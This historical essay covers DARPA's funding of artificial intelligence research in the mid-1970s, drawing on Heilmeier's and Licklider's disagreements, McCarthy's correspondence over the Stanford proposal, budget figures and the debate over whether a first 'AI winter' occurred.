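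But Heilmeier did not always wait for a willing buyer. He told DARPA's interviewer that the Air Force was "dead set" against the agency building its radar-evading aircraft, and that he had to win over the Air Force's chief of staff to get any help. The Army was equally unwilling to help with a light armoured vehicle. He was prepared to overrule the users when he could see what a new capability would do for them. He could explain the aircraft in a sentence: its designers would give up aerodynamic performance to make it harder to detect by radar. Nobody had given him a comparable explanation of AI, and he admitted that he did not understand some of the research. The lack of a buyer seems to have been only part of Licklider's problem, because he had also failed to convince Heilmeier, the one official who could go ahead without one.

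Licklider was thinking about the next ten years, while Heilmeier wanted something useful at once. Heilmeier made exceptions here too. He wanted a commander to be able to ask a computer a question and get a quick answer from its databases, at a time when getting one could take a week. He said that in the 1970s "we didn't have the foggiest idea of how to produce it", and that the work did not achieve this while he was director. He supported it because he could picture the officer who would use it. He later said that computer science had needed inventions that took longer than his other projects, and that he had perhaps given it too little time because of the silver bullets.

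Heilmeier and Licklider disagreed most about evidence. Licklider pointed to past results of open-ended research, such as time-sharing, LISP and the ARPANET. These are good evidence that such research can produce useful results, but he had picked the successes, so they could not show whether the next $50 million would produce results as good. Heilmeier wanted to try AI on actual defence tasks, where an enthusiast would find it much harder to explain away a failure. Those trials would show what the field could do in 1975, but not what the same research might make possible in 1985, which was the reason Licklider gave for funding it.

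Their accounts also differ on the future of basic research. In 2007 Heilmeier described a bargain in which the researchers worked on near-term problems and DARPA kept funding basic research in AI. Licklider reported no such promise in April 1975, only a wish that other agencies would take over the basic research or share its cost. Heilmeier said both sides gave a little, so he may have offered the bargain later, after he met the researchers. Licklider's notes are the better evidence of what Heilmeier wanted at the end of March, because Licklider wrote them the morning after the meeting.

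## The Stanford proposal, Licklider's departure and AI funding afterwards

The Stanford AI Laboratory was asking DARPA for new funding during Licklider's last months in office, and some of the correspondence survives in the laboratory's computer files. Licklider sent the laboratory's director, John McCarthy, detailed comments on a draft proposal. McCarthy (1975) wrote a reply in a file dated 21 February, about five weeks before the Easter Message.

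McCarthy was grateful for the comments. They had given his group leaders a reasonably clear idea of what DARPA wanted, and one leader said the experience had "restored his faith in the government". McCarthy promised a new version by 6 March, with an introduction that would explain which problems AI might solve and when, almost all of it in terms a non-scientist could follow. He would move technical material to appendices but did not want to drop it, because the differences between his laboratory's methods and other people's were often technical. He also thought a congressional staff member or the National Academy of Sciences might one day have to review the field.

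Licklider had asked how the work would fit in with the National Software Works, a DARPA project to share programming tools over the ARPANET. McCarthy called it "committee science" and warned that if the Defense Department enforced one approach to programming, it would probably be the wrong one. Asked whether the proposal could leave out chess, McCarthy cited the Russian computer scientist A. S. Kronrod, who had called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. McCarthy added that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a geneticist cannot keep a thousand of them in a bottle. He conceded that most chess programs had been written for sport and had taught researchers little. His laboratory was using chess only to study how to match human reasoning. The text stops as he begins to compare a chess problem with one in military intelligence, so it may be a draft.

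At this stage Licklider was mostly asking for a clearer and more tactful description of the research, much as Roberts had restated his programmes for Congress, but by August a better description was no longer enough.

### The AI roadmap

In the meantime the front office had asked for a plan for the whole field. An outline of this "roadmap", probably by IPTO, survives in a computer file dated 7 May 1975. The plan would cover scientific and military objectives, the organization of the work and ways of testing it. The front office had changed its guidance little since Easter, although it now suggested that the White House's budget office could help bring in other agencies. The outline gave a reason for spreading the cost that had little to do with military value. DARPA was providing perhaps 75 per cent of all support for AI (the writer put a question mark after the figure), which was too much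 for one source.

The outline made a better case for AI's past usefulness than the Easter Message had, because it named users. A Navy software centre was running a time-sharing system that Berkeley had developed with DARPA funding. The Naval Research Laboratory and NASA used programs that did algebra, and General Motors had a computer-controlled arm. But the clearest military benefits still came from programming methods, and the outline named no military users for DENDRAL or MYCIN.

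It put DARPA's past investment in AI at more than $35 million, whereas Licklider had written "more than $50 million" five weeks earlier. Telepolis quotes Newell's recollection that Heilmeier used to say "We have spent $35 million getting this started", so the front office probably used the lower figure. The two totals may cover different work, but neither came with an explanation.

AI researchers had been through something similar before. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Feigenbaum and Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum recalled that in about 1970 or 1971 Lukasik began asking what AI had done for him lately. The researchers replied with a long document, and DENDRAL's success persuaded Lukasik that better things would follow, but Heilmeier was harder to persuade with promises of future results.

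### Formal reasoning

On 25 August Licklider sent McCarthy a first reaction to the Stanford proposal and apologized that most of it was negative. The laboratory wanted considerably more money than DARPA had budgeted, and one section was still too vague. Officials at headquarters were also unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, in which researchers express knowledge in mathematical logic so that a computer can draw conclusions from it or check a proof. They thought that understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". Licklider did like the laboratory's reoriented work on computer vision.

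Formal reasoning was McCarthy's own subject. He replied, apparently the same day, in a message titled *Reaction to reaction* (McCarthy, 1975). He complained that he was becoming an administrator who found money for a collection of separate projects and had no say in which research was most promising. If that was the only choice, he would stop being principal investigator. He called formal reasoning one of the fundamental scientific problems of AI and said that only Stanford was working on it. If he could not keep up a viable effort, he would give up DARPA's support rather than the subject and confine himself to paper studies, which he suspected would suit headquarters quite well.

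McCarthy suggested that Licklider bring in consultants if anyone doubted the scientific importance of formal reasoning, and offered to defend it before the Jasons, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon. This did not really answer the objection, which was about defence. More relevantly, he also suggested that a similar group consider whether the Defense Department's applied AI needed a core of basic research, since he and Heilmeier's staff disagreed about that.

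He also worried about the form of the budget. If the final proposal allocated a sum to each group, the group leaders would come to expect it, and he would find it hard to move money between them. Feigenbaum remembered much looser arrangements in the 1960s, when he could have switched to a new problem halfway through a year without DARPA objecting. An itemized budget made it easier for officials to reduce funding for formal reasoning without reducing it for vision.

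McCarthy ended by apologizing for making things more tense just before Licklider went back to MIT. On 27 August Russell told him that the review of the proposal had begun, but a final decision would have to wait for a budget meeting with Heilmeier on 3 September.

McCarthy had not carried out his threat by March 1977, when he was still negotiating with DARPA. McCarthy (1977) told an official he called Dave, probably David Carlstrom of IPTO, that the agency was making a serious mistake. The laboratory had budgeted $566,000 for basic AI research, formal reasoning and the mathematical theory of computation, but DARPA's revised budget allowed $200,000. He proposed that DARPA pay $300,000 while he looked for the rest elsewhere, mainly at the National Science Foundation. Without the additional $100,000, he would have to cut back the work in July.

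DARPA's figure was 65 per cent below the laboratory's request. McCarthy did not compare it with the previous year's budget, so this was not necessarily a 65 per cent cut in spending. His figures also left out the laboratory's other work. Still, he clearly believed that DARPA had decided to shrink this research, and he was now asking a civilian agency to share the cost, as Heilmeier had wanted in 1975. The foundation's money could not easily replace DARPA's. McCarthy said the foundation was reluctant to pay for research associates, and Feigenbaum recalled that its typical grant in his early years at Stanford was only $25,000 to $35,000.

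### Licklider's successor

Licklider returned to MIT in September 1975, as planned. IPTO's directors had usually chosen their own successors, but according to Telepolis, Heilmeier chose this one. He picked Russell, the colonel on Licklider's staff, because he thought they could work together.

Researchers had been used to having one of their own as director. Newell said that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves", so they could argue with a researcher as equals. He admitted a couple of exceptions. Feigenbaum mentioned one, Robert Taylor, who became director in 1966 without a doctorate or a background in computer science. Many researchers thought this odd, but the office began the ARPANET under Taylor.

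Russell's appointment only partly confirmed Licklider's fear that an enthusiast for applications would replace him. Russell already knew the programme from working on it under Licklider. But AI was not his field, and it was probably harder for him than for Licklider to tell Heilmeier that a piece of AI research was worth keeping for its own sake.

### What DARPA spent on AI

Heilmeier gave Congress figures for the following years in DARPA's programme statement for fiscal 1978. Only those for 1976 are actual spending.

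| Millions of dollars, by fiscal year | 1976 (actual) | 1977 (estimate) | 1978 (estimate) | 1979 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Systems | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Image Understanding | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Speech Processing | 5.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| DARPA's total budget | 214.0 | 235.4 | 280.5 | 322.4 |

Funding before 1976 is less certain. If IPTO kept to the flat funding that Heilmeier had set at Easter, with intelligent terminals as an extra, Intelligent Systems received slightly less than $8 million in 1975. These figures show no sign of a collapse, since the budget for Intelligent Systems held up in Heilmeier's first full year and was expected to rise by 13 per cent in the next.

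In the later estimates, funding for Intelligent Systems would shrink in both 1978 and 1979, while DARPA was allowing about 7 per cent a year for inflation. The agency's total budget was growing quickly, so the programme's share would fall from 3.7 per cent in 1976 to 2.1 per cent in 1979. With speech and image work included, the total was expected to fall as early as 1977, from $17.1 million to $15.3 million.

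Under Heilmeier, the basic research budget for computer and communications sciences, which included Intelligent Systems and Image Understanding, was to grow from $15.6 million in 1976 to $22.3 million in 1979. Nearly all the growth was for networks and for what DARPA called advanced digital structures. Heilmeier told Congress that the department had funded too much of its technology at a steady "level of effort", and that spreading out a promising project usually meant its results never arrived.

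The totals also don't show changes within Intelligent Systems. McCarthy's theoretical work could lose support while the programme as a whole gained. Feigenbaum, also at Stanford, called the Heilmeier years "rough" and said it had been hard to get proposals approved, but he remembered only small budget cuts, or none. During his second term, Licklider had told Feigenbaum to ask for twice as much, and Feigenbaum's DARPA budget grew from about $200,000 to $400,000 and eventually to $800,000. Feigenbaum was speaking from memory and misdated Heilmeier's term by a year or two, but the contrast with McCarthy is believable because Feigenbaum built programs around specialists' knowledge and DARPA wanted one for sonar.

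### Speech, sonar and Morse code

Speech understanding was the largest program lost. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives its history. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a limited subject, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. He committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971 and planned to continue for five more.

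At the end of the first five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay, and BBN demonstrated another. Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. Nobody had settered in advance exactly how to test the systems, and researchers and DARPA officials disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years. In the 1977 estimates, DARPA's spending on speech fell by $2.8 million, close to the programme's annual cost. Research continued on sending compressed speech over packet networks, Licklider's second goal for speech.

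This episode partly supports each side. The programme had a target and a deadline, but it lacked a properly defined "final exam" of the kind Heilmeier required in his catechism. But the research proved valuable. DRAGON, a Carnegie Mellon program that was also part of the DARPA effort, used statistical methods to recognize continuous speech, and its creators later founded one of the leading companies in the field. DARPA did not resume large-scale work on speech recognition until 1984, although IBM and others continued theirs.

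The main evidence for the sonar and Morse code work is Heilmeier's recollection. Experienced Navy operators could recognize a submarine from wavy lines on a paper recording, and he wanted a computer to do the same. Feigenbaum's HASP project was IPTO's attempt at this. In Morse code, the aim was to work out what a message said and to identify the sender from the operator's individual touch on the key. Heilmeier said the researchers had been "reasonably successful" at both.

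That was thirty years later, and he gave no test results. In the fiscal 1978 statement, DARPA said only that it was "attempting to apply" machine intelligence to Morse code and anti-submarine warfare. Heilmeier said the projects also allowed him to tell Congress that AI research was producing something useful. This may well have helped protect the field's budget, though not McCarthy's part of it.

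### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Popular accounts often describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when funding and confidence fell, and usually blame DARPA for much of the decline in the United States. Telepolis makes a related complaint about computer science generally, arguing that Heilmeier took away the independence that had let IPTO's directors support basic research, and that the pressure for products cut off the supply of new ideas. Newell thought that some DARPA officials talked about applications mainly to obtain money for research, while others simply wanted results. He took Heilmeier's remark about the $35 million as an example of the second attitude, meaning "You have had your vacation".

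The National Research Council found less financial damage, concluding that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much" after Roberts made AI a formal programme, although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. Robotics was an exception. A critical British report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 and a later American review led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. The council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews, but the budget figures for 1976 and 1977 broadly agree with its findings. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) is even more sympathetic to Heilmeier. She describes him as a mediator between the Pentagon's leaders and the researchers, and says he tried to keep AI open to research while making it useful. That fits Feigenbaum's experience,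 but McCarthy would hardly have agreed with it.

The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the idea of an AI winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). He reports that SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared steadily more often in books during the 1970s. He suspects that the story of a winter comes largely from a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

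These figures are good evidence that interest in AI was growing, but weak evidence about funding. People could join SIGART without a research grant, and a book might mention AI only to criticize it. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories would have felt any slowdown at DARPA most, and they were doing much of the field's most expensive work. In a podcast interview summarized by TWiT, he acknowledged that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had felt a funding "frost". That description fits McCarthy's formal reasoning group and the speech researchers, but not Feigenbaum, whose DARPA budget was growing.
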